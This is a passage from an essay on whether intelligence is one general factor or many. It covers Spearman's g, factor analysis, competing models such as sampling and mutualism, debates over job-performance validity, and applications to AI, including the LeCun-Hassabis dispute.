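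Spearman also claimed that general intelligence and the ability to discriminate between sensations correspond almost perfectly, a claim that has held up much less well than the positive correlations he found. He based it on a correction for measurement error, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. He tested the correction by having a man and a woman each fire a rifle repeatedly at a target with numbered bands. The man's hits correlated with the woman's at only 0.52, but his own rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and hers at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 gives about 1.00, which is correct because both had aimed at the same bands. With data from fewer than 33 boys at the preparatory school, however, one version of the correction gave 1.04, higher than any real correlation can be, and Spearman averaged it with 0.96 from another version to get exactly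 1.00.

### One factor at the top of three levels

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the positive manifold, the tendency of scores on different tests to correlate positively, as robust across test batteries, populations and cultures. Psychologists summarise these correlations with a general factor, usually written *g*, which they extract using factor analysis. A person's *g* score is in effect a weighted average of their test results, with more weight on the tests that correlate most strongly with the others.

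One factor can't explain all the correlations between tests, because similar tests correlate more strongly with each other than *g* alone would produce. Spearman himself noticed this when he compared two kinds of Latin exercise with two kinds of French. What the Latin exercises had in common overlapped by only 74% with what the French ones had in common. In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), the American psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and arranged the results in three levels. The bottom level contains many narrow abilities, such as spelling. The middle level contains a few broad ones, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned). The broad abilities also correlate with one another, and *g*, at the top, summarises those correlations.

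*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports that the general factor, *g*, usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance among people's test scores, and that it accounted for 66% in a sample of language models. The rest of the variance in human scores comes from broad abilities, narrow abilities and error, so two people with the same *g* can have quite different strengths.

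Still, the choice of tests matters less than the example of P, Q and R might suggest. In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues extracted general factors from different test batteries and found that the factors correlated above 0.95. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) likewise notes that a wide range of sensible batteries and scoring formulas give very similar estimates of *g*. Among people, then, most reasonable weightings nearly agree on the kinds of task that psychologists put in batteries, which are mostly short, solitary tasks with right answers.

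People's ranking on these tests is also fairly stable over time. *Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, 2024) combined 205 longitudinal studies covering 87,408 participants. When people took a test at age 20 and again five years later, the correlation between their two scores averaged 0.76. The correlation was low for preschool children and rose rapidly with age.

### What the scores predict

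The best-known figures for schools come from a 2007 study by Ian Deary and colleagues, which followed more than 70,000 English children who took reasoning tests at 11 and national examinations at 16. The general factor in the tests, *g*, correlated at 0.81 with the general factor in the examination results. Differences in *g* accounted for 59% of the variance in mathematics results but only 18% in art and design. Of the children with average *g*, 58% got at least five good passes, compared with 91% of those one standard deviation higher (about the 84th percentile) and 16% of those one standard deviation lower.

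These are very strong relationships by the standards of psychology, partly because both kinds of test require a child to sit still and solve set problems on paper. Alfred Binet devised the first practical intelligence test in 1905 to find children who needed extra help at school, and later tests descend from this attempt to predict school success.

Job performance is a harder test of *g*, and the size of the correlation between the two is disputed. *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004) presented evidence that *g* predicts performance within an occupation better than any other ability, trait or disposition, and better than experience. The standard figure was a correlation of 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. That figure came from studies of a United States government test battery in jobs of medium complexity, where the average correlation between test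 scores and supervisors' ratings was 0.28.

Hunter raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.51 by making two corrections. The first was for unreliable ratings. Supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and Hunter assumed that their ratings had a reliability of 0.60. Dividing 0.28 by the square root of 0.60 gives 0.36. The second correction was for restriction of range. Employers have already turned some applicants away, so the people in a job differ less from one another than the applicants did, which lowers the correlation. Height predicts little about success among professional basketball players for the same reason. This correction added 42%, bringing the correlation to 0.51.

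Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), rejected the second correction. Employers had not used the battery to choose the workers in these studies, so hiring could have narrowed the range of scores only indirectly, through another selection method that favoured high scorers. To justify Hunter's figure, that method would have to correlate with the test at 0.80 or more. The highest correlations they could find between ability tests and other selection methods were around 0.50, which would usually justify raising the estimate by less than 10%. They therefore left out the correction, combined the battery's older and newer studies with European ones, and arrived at 0.31. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions, replaced ability tests as the best predictor.

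A later analysis, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), found a still lower correlation of 0.22 after corrections and 0.16 before them. It covered 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it accounts for, so the three estimates of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.22 correspond to about 26%, 10% and 5% of the variance in job performance.

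Defenders of the older estimate have replied at length. In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) disputed the reasons for leaving studies of existing employees uncorrected. Other critics point out that Hunter measured how much the range had narrowed, rather than guessing, by comparing the spread of scores in each study with the larger spread in the working population. Employees also leave, get promoted or lose their jobs for reasons connected with ability, which narrows the range further. Hunter, Schmidt and Huy Le had earlier argued that the usual corrections were too small, and estimated that previous analyses had understated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance by about 25%.

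On the other side, Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, attribute part of the overcorrection to national norms, because the people who apply for a particular job in a particular place vary less than the whole population. Sackett and colleagues have since stressed that they favour a correction wherever researchers know enough about the applicants to make one, though researchers seldom do. If some narrowing is nearly always present, 0.31 is probably a little low. I have little confidence in 0.51 either, since nobody has explained how hiring by other methods could have had such a large effect.

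Another reply, *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, accepts that ability tests predict supervisors' ratings weakly but reports much higher correlations with simulations of the work itself. In a large United States Army study, general mental ability correlated at 0.15 with a factor behind soldiers' ratings from supervisors and peers, and at 0.65 with their general proficiency at soldiering. Supervisors may be poor judges, but they may also notice things that a simulation leaves out, such as whether a soldier is reliable or helps others. The argument continues, with Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) defending the use of ability tests in hiring and admissions in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

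Even an undisputed correlation of 0.51 would not show that *g* is a single cause, since a summary measure such as a price index can predict an election result without itself acting on voters.

### A factor analysis by hand

A small example shows what the factor consists of. Put every test on a scale with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In Spearman's model,

score = loading × *g* + specific part

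where *g* also has a variance of 1, and the specific part is whatever affects that test alone, including luck. The loading is the test's correlation with *g*. Specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to one another, so two tests can correlate only through *g*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

Suppose four tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The first two then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The first correlates at 0.48 with the third and 0.40 with the fourth. The second correlates at 0.42 with the third and 0.35 with the fourth, and the last two correlate at 0.30.

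Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that comes from *g*, which is 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25 for the four tests. These average 0.435, so the factor explains 43.5% of the variance, a typical result for a human battery. Some researchers instead report the first principal component, the weighted total of the tests that captures as much variance as possible. It includes some of the specific parts, and it accounts for about 57% of the variance in these four tests. This is partly why published figures for the general factor differ. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* gives 40 to 60% for the first principal component.

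A researcher starts with the correlations and works back to the loadings. Multiplying 0.56 by 0.48 and dividing by 0.42 cancels the loadings of the second and third tests and leaves 0.64, the square of the first test's loading. The model can also be tested, because a single factor requires three products to be equal: 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42. Here each is 0.168. For Spearman's four school subjects the corresponding products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are close given his small sample of boys. In large modern batteries the differences are too big to be due to chance, so psychologists add the broad factors in the middle of Carroll's hierarchy to account for them.

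### The same correlations without a common cause

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that this pattern can arise without a general ability. He supposed that the mind has many small elements, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. The elements are independent, so a person who is strong in one is no more likely to be strong in any other.

Suppose there are 10,000 elements, each varying equally among people, and a test score is the sum of the elements that the test uses. The four tests draw at random on 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% of the elements, so the first uses 6,400 and the second 4,900. We expect 49% of the first test's elements, or 3,136, to be in the second as well. The correlation between the two scores is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two tests' sizes. The square root of 6,400 × 4,900 is 5,600, so the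 correlation is 3,136/5,600 = 0.56, as before.

| Tests | Elements used by each | Expected shared elements | Square root of the product | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6,400 and 4,900 | 3,136 | 5,600 | 0.56 |
| 1 and 3 | 6,400 and 3,600 | 2,304 | 4,800 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 4 | 6,400 and 2,500 | 1,600 | 4,000 | 0.40 |
| 2 and 3 | 4,900 and 3,600 | 1,764 | 4,200 | 0.42 |
| 2 and 4 | 4,900 and 2,500 | 1,225 | 3,500 | 0.35 |
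| 3 and 4 | 3,600 and 2,500 | 900 | 3,000 | 0.30 |

A factor analysis of these correlations gives loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 and a general factor that explains 43.5% of the variance. The factor corresponds to the total of all 10,000 elements, with which the first test correlates at exactly 0.8. But that total is only a sum, and nothing in the model acts on all the tests at once.

van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare the two interpretations to a set of thermometers and an economic index. If several cheap thermometers rise and fall together, the temperature is causing their readings. An economic index also summarises many figures that move together, but the index does not make any company prosper. Spearman's *g* is like the temperature and Thomson's total is like the index.

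The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck criticized Thomson's theory, arguing that some very narrow tests correlate highly with *g*, although a narrow test should use few elements. They added that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards often correlate only modestly, although the two tasks must share a great deal. They also argued that brain damage can destroy one ability and spare the others. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt how solid these findings are, and they think some sampling is unavoidable because nobody has built a test that uses only one ability.

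### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and others proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in 2006, in which abilities start out independent and become correlated because growth in one helps the others. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so gets better at reasoning, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean.

They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

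dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one ability, aᵢ its growth rate and Kᵢ the limit it would reach on its own, which depends on genes and environment. The first term describes growth that slows as the ability approaches its limit. The second adds the help from every other ability xⱼ, with strength Mᵢⱼ. Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the help it receives, or xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

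If vocabulary and reasoning help each other with a strength of 0.3, a child whose limits are both 10 ends up at 14.3 on each. A second child with a vocabulary limit of 12 and the same reasoning limit reaches 16.5 in vocabulary and 14.9 in reasoning. The second child reasons better only because of the extra vocabulary. If the two limits vary equally and independently across many children, the adult abilities correlate at 0.55. Van der Maas and colleagues report that when all the abilities help each other equally, the model implies exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings.

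Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, modifies Thomson's idea. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, the theory holds that tests draw more often on domain-general processes, such as the control of attention, than on processes that belong to one domain, such as language or spatial thinking. Someone who is easily distracted will therefore lose marks on nearly every test. On this account, *g* emerges from the overlap in the processes that different tests use, and is not attention or any other single process.

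### Telling the explanations apart

Because these theories can produce identical correlations among test scores, more factor analysis of those correlations can't decide between them. Evidence about change over time is more useful. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* describes a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with better vocabularies improved more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model with a causal *g* or one in which people use reasoning to acquire knowledge. Mutualism predicts this result, though something the model left out, such as better schooling, could have produced part of it.

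An experiment would provide stronger evidence. If *g* is a cause, raising it should raise scores on every test in proportion to the test's loading on *g*. If Thomson was right, training should help only with tests that use the trained elements. Under mutualism, training one ability should later help others grow. In practice, training seldom improves much beyond closely related abilities. This seems to count against mutualism, but van der Maas and colleagues reply that all the correlations can be positive even if abilities help each other only weakly and in scattered cases, and some hinder others.

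The psychologist Gilles Gignac reasoned that if abilities become correlated by helping each other, as mutualism holds, they should be less correlated in young children. He found that the general factor is already stable from about the age of three and took this as evidence against mutualism. Van der Maas and Kan replied that mutualism does not make this prediction.

The most direct support for a causal *g* would be a measurable property of the brain that differs between people and affects every test. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* mentions mental energy, suggested by Spearman, and mental speed among the candidates. None has won general acceptance in more than a century. Van der Maas and colleagues consider this the main weakness of the theory, and they now think that sampling, mutualism and a few central processes such as working memory may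 all contribute. On present evidence, a combination of causes seems more likely than a single one.

### Is *g* a thing?

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the biologist Stephen Jay Gould accused intelligence researchers of reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing. He attacked the use of test scores to rank races and classes and to justify eugenics, but he also made a technical argument. Factor analysis allows several equally accurate descriptions of the same correlations. In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone had described them with separate factors for verbal ability, spatial ability and so on, but no general factor. Gould argued that *g* can't be a real object in the head if it appears in one description and disappears in another that fits just as well.

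The statistician Cosma Shalizi pointed out in his essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that whenever a set of tests all correlate positively, the mathematics guarantees a leading factor on which every test loads positively. Extracting *g* therefore adds no evidence beyond the correlations themselves. He also noted that psychologists tend to accept a new test as an intelligence test only if it correlates with the old ones, so the positive manifold may partly reflect how they choose their tests.

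Jensen, the best-known defender of *g*, replied to Gould that scientists routinely postulate things they can't observe directly and judge them by how much they explain. He called *g* both a "distillate" of test performance and a biologically based variable. Linda Gottfredson, another American psychologist, argued in *Why g Matters* (1997) that *g* reflects a general ability to deal with complexity, which makes it useful in many jobs and in everyday life.

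Thurstone's separate factors correlate with one another, so a general factor reappears one level up, as in Carroll's hierarchy. This weakens Gould's argument about alternative descriptions. Shalizi's first point is correct, but the positive correlations still need an explanation, because nothing in mathematics requires them. Choosing tests that fit can't fully explain them, because Spearman found positive correlations in school examinations before practical intelligence tests existed, and nobody had selected Classics and French because they correlated.

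The charge does hold against anyone who infers a single cause from the factor without further evidence, as Boring did when he compared the factor to the power of a machine. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* defines *g* more modestly, as the number that best compresses the results of a battery of tests. By that definition, *g* is real in the way an average is. *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence* notes that some researchers now treat the factor as a mathematical consequence of many processes and still use it to summarise scores.

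### Differences between people

Factor analysis requires a group of people whose scores differ. If everyone had identical scores, there would be no correlations and no *g*, although each person could think as well as before. Learning a first language is an impressive achievement, but it contributes almost nothing to differences in test scores because nearly every child does it.

The general factor therefore describes how people differ, not how any one of them thinks. Van der Maas and colleagues give the example of chess. The amount of training may account for why some people play better than others, but it does little to explain how anyone chooses a move. Similarly, a general factor across people does not imply that each brain has a single general intelligence module. According to *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, theorists of general intelligence make this inference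 when they treat a factor found by comparing people as an ability inside each person that is responsible for their performance.

The general factor is also specific to the group whose test scores produced it, so a score that indicates broad ability in a person does not necessarily indicate it in a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel made this point about language models' IQ results.

### What an IQ score measures

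IQ originally stood for intelligence quotient. Psychologists divided a child's mental age, the age at which an average child does equally well, by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A five-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old therefore had an IQ of 200. This formula did not work for adults, because test performance does not keep rising with age. It would give a 40-year-old who performed like an average 80-year-old an IQ of 200, even though that performance is not unusually good.

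Modern IQ tests score people relative to others of the same age. The publisher gives the test to a large sample, then sets the average score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15 points. An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the average, higher than about 98% of people. Because scores are relative to age, a child can learn a lot between the ages of 8 and 15 and keep the same IQ. Average performance rose in many countries during the twentieth century, by roughly three IQ points a decade, and publishers kept resetting the average to 100.

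An IQ of 140 is twice an IQ of 70, but it does not indicate twice the intelligence, because the scale's zero is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale. If psychologists had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, the same two people would score 767 and 300, a ratio of more than two and a half. The scale also cannot distinguish between levels of ability above the range of the comparison group. A person who answers every question correctly gets the same top score as anyone or anything that could have answered much harder questions.

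## The view that there are many intelligences

The general factor summarises results on the tests that psychologists chose to give. Some researchers doubt that this or any other single number can cover everything people call intelligent. Their three reasons are that human abilities are independent of each other, that getting better at one thing makes a mind worse at something else, and that there is no right way to add abilities up. Any of these could be true without the others. Abilities might be correlated in people, for instance, and still have no correct weighting.

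### Gardner and Sternberg

The Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner made the best-known case for separate abilities in *Frames of Mind* (1983). He looked beyond test scores to brain injuries, child prodigies, other cultures and other species, and asked which human abilities look like distinct systems. He used eight criteria for calling an ability an intelligence:

1. Brain damage can destroy it or spare it while doing the opposite to other abilities.
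2. Some people, such as prodigies, have it to an extreme degree without being exceptional at other things.
3. It has a core operation of its own, such as telling pitches apart in music.
4. It develops along its own path, from beginner to recognisable expert.
5. It has a plausible evolutionary history.
6. Laboratory experiments support its separateness, for example by showing that it interferes little with other tasks.
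7. Test scores support its separateness.
8. People have invented symbols for it, such as numerals or musical notation.

The Russian composer Vissarion Shebalin illustrates the first criterion. After a series of strokes, he lost much of his ability to speak and understand speech but went on composing. Gardner did not require every candidate to meet all eight criteria, and admitted that his selection resembled an artistic judgement more than a scientific assessment. He chose seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic (skilled movement), interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). In the 1990s he added an eighth, the naturalist's ability to recognise kinds of plants and animals.

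Brain injuries show that different abilities depend on different parts of the brain, but not that these abilities vary independently among people. A car's brakes can fail while its engine still runs, yet expensive cars tend to have both better brakes and better engines.

In 2006, Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested whether Gardner's eight intelligences are independent of one another by giving 200 adults two tests for each. A factor analysis produced a large general factor. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalist and interpersonal tests all had substantial loadings on it, while the musical, bodily and intrapersonal tests had lower ones.

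Gardner replied that most psychological tests draw on linguistic and logical skill whatever they are supposed to measure, so their scores are bound to correlate. He wanted assessments that use the materials of each domain, such as having a child take a machine apart or sing a tune. He and Thomas Hatch had reported in 1989 that a set of activities like these produced few significant correlations among 20 preschool children. But with 20 children, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to count as significant by the usual standard, so the study would have missed most correlations of the size psychologists normally find.

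Gardner's objection has some force for the interpersonal tests, since answering questions about people on paper is not the same as dealing with them. It is less persuasive for spatial tests that use few words. Visser and colleagues also chose their tests to fit his descriptions of the intelligences. The evidence is against full independence for at least five of the eight intelligences, but it is compatible with several partly separate abilities, as in the middle level of Carroll's hierarchy. Some critics say that musical and athletic gifts are talents, not intelligences. Gardner was willing to call them talents if people also called skill with words and numbers a talent.

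Robert Sternberg, then a psychologist at Yale, proposed a shorter list of three abilities in 1985. People use analytic ability to solve set problems like those in conventional tests, creative ability to cope with new situations, and practical ability to deal with everyday life. In a study published in 2001, he and his colleagues asked Kenyan village children about the herbal medicines their families used. Children who knew more about the medicines tended to do worse on vocabulary tests. One likely reason is that families differ in whether they expect children to spend time on schoolwork or on traditional knowledge. In 2006 Sternberg reported that adding tests of creative and practical ability to school grades and admissions test scores improved predictions of American students' first-year college grades.

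In 2003, the psychologist Nathan Brody reanalysed results from Sternberg's earlier test and found that the analytic, creative and practical scores correlated with each other and with conventional measures of general ability. A test can improve a prediction even if its scores correlate with those of tests already in use.

### Exploring, exploiting and teaching

The Kenyan children's results look more like a trade-off than like independence, because time spent learning about herbs leaves less time for vocabulary. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, thinks there are deeper trade-offs between ways of thinking. She rejects the idea that intelligence rises until about 35 and then declines. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Alison Gopnik on Children, AI, and Modes of Thinking*, she described children, adults and old people as having different kinds of intelligence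 instead of different amounts of "one magic thing".

In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, Gopnik (2020) takes the main trade-off from computer science, between exploiting (using what you already know) and exploring (trying something that might turn out better or worse). Her example is choosing between a reliable restaurant and a new one.

Suppose you rate your usual restaurant 5 out of 10, and a new one is equally likely to be an 8 or a 1. The new one averages 4.5, so on your last night in town the usual place is the better choice. If you have ten nights left, going to the usual place every time gives a total of 50. Trying the new one once and then sticking with the better of the two gives an average of 4.5 for the first night and 6.5 for each of the other nine, for a total of 63. Exploring lowers the expected rating of that night's meal, so it is worthwhile only if you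 have time left to use what you learn. It is therefore usually better to explore first and exploit later.

Searching for an explanation involves a similar choice. Imagine seven possible explanations in a row, with scores of 2, 5, 3, 1, 4, 9 and 6. A cautious thinker who starts at the first and moves one place at a time, only to a higher score, will stop at 5. Someone who jumps at random will eventually find the 9, but will then jump away from it. Computer scientists address both problems with simulated annealing, a method named after the slow cooling that strengthens metal. The search starts with large random jumps and gradually becomes more cautious.

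Gopnik argues that childhood is evolution's version of this method. Young children are impulsive, easily distracted and bad at planning, which makes it harder for them to get things done but helps them discover what is possible. Others have to provide for them in the meantime. A four-year-old's brain uses more than 60% of the body's energy at rest, compared with about 20% in an adult. Even in foraging societies, children cannot feed themselves until they are at least 15, whereas chimpanzees can at about seven. Chickens peck for grain competently from birth and mature within weeks, but they learn little, while young crows depend on their parents for as long as a year or two and become very good learners.

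Gopnik and her colleagues tested the idea with a box that lights up when certain blocks are on it. When the box followed an obvious rule, adults were better at working it out. When it followed an unlikely one, such as needing two particular blocks at once, four-year-olds did better than college students. Neither group did better on both problems, as with P and R in the example of the three systems. But this may reflect what adults know about machines more than a different kind of intelligence. Most switches work on their own, so it is reasonable for an adult to expect one block to be enough.

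In Gopnik's account, old age brings a third set of abilities, for care and teaching. People live some 20 years longer than chimpanzees, and women live long past the age when they can have children, which is rare among mammals. Gopnik told Carroll that grandparents seem to pass on more of a culture's songs and stories than parents do, because parents are busy keeping children alive and fed. Among orcas, old females lead the group to places where they found food in earlier shortages. Teaching can also slow a task down, because a good teacher lets a learner make mistakes that aren't dangerous, even when taking over would be quicker. The evidence for a distinct intelligence of old age is weaker than the evidence about children, since grandparents may tell more stories only because they have more time.

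Trade-offs between abilities are consistent with the positive correlations among test scores. A household that spends more on its car has less left for its house, but across a town, households with expensive cars also tend to have expensive houses because some households have more money. Similarly, each person may have to give up some of one ability to gain another, while differences in health, schooling or genes make some people better at both.

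### Whether more resources remove the trade-off

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, expected trade-offs to rule out a machine that is best at everything. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his site The Technium, he stated this as a maxim of engineering: "You cannot optimize every dimension." He argued that a mind that does everything will be like a Swiss army knife, adequate at many jobs but outstanding at none.

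The view that there are many intelligences is more convincing when systems have equal resources. Suppose skill at a task equals the effort a system puts into it. Two specialists, each with 10 units of effort, score 10 on their own task and 0 on the other's. A generalist with 30 units can score 15 on both tasks, so it beats both specialists at their own tasks. A specialist with 30 units would beat the generalist at one task, but the smaller specialists would still lose to the generalist.

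In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue for specialisation on the grounds that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each falls towards zero. This is true if the tasks have nothing in common, but learning to read helps with law, medicine and cookery, so a generalist spends less energy on each subject than it would if it learned each one separately. General language models now write programs, translate and summarise, often better than the specialised software that people once built for each job, which counts against Kelly's maxim as a prediction about these tasks.

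Machines can also divide exploring from exploiting in ways that a person cannot. Gopnik notes that honeybees do this with scouts and workers. A company can likewise run many copies of one program, using some to try unlikely ideas and the others to work on the best idea so far. Users can also change how random a language model's output is from one request to the next, using a setting called temperature.

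Even so, computer time spent exploring can't be used for other work, and adding resources only increases the amount to be divided. Some choices also allow only one attempt. A company with one factory to build can't try every design, however many copies of its planning software it runs. More resources can therefore make a machine better than a person at both exploring and exploiting, but the machine still has to trade one off against the other.

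### LeCun and Hassabis

A public argument in December 2025 also concerned the importance of finite resources. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported his objection that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. He gave the example of chess, which he thinks people play terribly because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

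Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but he called the brain extremely general because, with enough time, memory and data, such a system can in theory learn anything computable. He described both brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, meaning computers that can run any program. In response to the chess example, he said that people may not play perfectly, but they invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

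LeCun also co-wrote the 2026 paper on specialisation, in which Goldfeder and colleagues respond directly to Hassabis. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but argue that it would make little difference if they were, because a brain with limited time, memory and attention can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't see what they are missing.

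A calculation shows how tiny the fraction is. Suppose a problem consists of 50 yes-or-no facts, and a solution gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of them. There are 2^50 combinations, about 1.1 quadrillion, so there are 2^(2^50) possible sets of answers. A brain that stored a quadrillion bits could be in at most 2^(10^15) states. Even if every state produced a different set of answers, the brain could give fewer than one in 2^(100 trillion) of the possible sets.

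The calculation supports LeCun, but nearly all those sets of answers are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn. Hassabis's theoretical standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could also run any program, so the standard doesn't distinguish people from machines that nobody calls intelligent. Kelly had already written in 2017 that all computers are equivalent only if we ignore time and memory.

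Goldfeder and colleagues also confuse how well people do things with how many things they can do. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player in history, is not objectively good at chess, since it is fairly easy to write a program that beats him. That is a fair comment on his level of play, but people usually mean range when they call human intelligence general, and someone who plays mediocre chess, cooks, drives and comforts a friend still has a wide range.

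One proposed alternative is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outperform people at anything important that they do, and to do useful things that they can't. It would be measured by how quickly a system learns new tasks. The proposal rejects the idea that human intelligence is general, but it still relies on measurement, so somebody would have to decide which tasks are important and how much each counts.

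Hassabis has since told a summit in New Delhi that current AI systems are "jagged intelligences", very good at some things and very poor at others, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*. He considers this unevenness the biggest obstacle to AGI, which he defines as having all the cognitive abilities people have. He therefore sees it as a fault that further research should remove.

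### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect the unevenness to last. Their argument does not require human abilities to be independent or to trade off, although they do cite Gardner for poor correlations among human skills, which is the weakest part of their evidence. The main argument starts from their definition of intelligence in terms of goals and environments, and has four steps:

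1. A wider range of goals and environments makes intelligence more general, but a system can be good at achieving some goals in some environments and bad at achieving others elsewhere.
2. There is no correct way to divide goals and environments into types or to weight the types.
3. A single score therefore depends on arbitrary choices, unless some real capacity underlies success in all of them.
4. Nobody has found such a capacity, so a single score is something we have constructed and could equally well construct differently.

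Chilson and Schwitzgebel support the last step with the example of vision. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, and AI researchers have worked on it for decades. It is far from clear that vision belongs to the same capacity as solving verbal puzzles, but leaving it out would exclude a large part of most people's thinking.

They also criticise "human level" as a milestone on the scale. It shifts, because people stopped treating chess as a peak of intellect once computers mastered it. It is vague about how to balance strengths against weaknesses, and penalising serious weaknesses more heavily is another arbitrary choice. Using humans as the standard is also hard to justify in principle, since apes have general intelligence too and nobody uses them. People would fail at nearly all their plans in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and a test that ignored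 echolocation would be unfair to dolphins.

The philosopher Susan Schneider had already criticised the idea that AI will move in order from narrow to human-level to superhuman. She calls systems such as ChatGPT "savant systems" because they far exceed people at some tasks and fall well short at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree, but note that many autistic people object to the word "savant". They instead distinguish "familiar intelligence", which resembles ours, from "strange intelligence", which does not. The resemblance can be in what a system does or in how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider AI the strangest intelligence that people have met so far.

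Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, have been used to illustrate strange intelligence. Researchers can change a picture so slightly that nobody notices and still make a classifier give an absurd label. In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues compared such programs to a Potemkin village, a façade with nothing behind it. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found otherwise. They altered pictures imperceptibly so that a classifier took, say, a dog for a cat, then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures with those wrong labels. To a person, the training pictures looked mislabeled. But the new classifier labeled ordinary photographs fairly well, so the alterations must have contained real information that people can't see.

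Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one ridiculous error does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people lack it. Nor does one high score, such as an IQ result, show that a system has broad abilities. Both points are sound, but they depend less on rejecting a single scale of intelligence than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest. Someone who defines intelligence as an average over a thousand tasks can also discount one failure, because it hardly changes the average. A surprising error can still matter a lot to anyone who plans to rely on the system for that task, whatever it implies about general ability.

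### Ranking without exact weights

Even without exact weights, more rankings are possible than pluralists often allow. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If nearly every sensible weighting gives the same ranking, that ranking is not arbitrary, even though any exact score would be.

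Rough agreement about how much each task should count can settle some comparisons but not others. Suppose everyone agrees that each task in the example of P, Q and R should count for between 30% and 70%. P then ranks above R whatever the exact weights, since R catches up only when one task counts for 80%. Q and R change places at 40%, so their order depends on the exact weights.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel can reply that any agreement about sensible weights reflects human interests. But they accept that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments someone cares about, and a ranking relative to human interests may be all that most people want. Ranking Bostrom's superintelligence above people doesn't require choosing weights, because a system that greatly exceeded people in every domain of interest would rank above them on any weighting of those domains, just as P ranks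 above Q. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a system is unlikely as long as AI is built differently from brains, but the argument about weights does not support that forecast.

The philosopher Tim Crane goes further in an interview with Alex Arnold, *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026). He regards intelligence as an evaluative concept, like morality or rationality, so that when we call a thought or action intelligent or unintelligent, we are judging how well it was done. Crane concludes that intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to discover and then build into a machine, although they can study particular human abilities. He also concludes that no scale of intelligence runs from bacteria to philosophers, and that there is no such thing as superintelligence.

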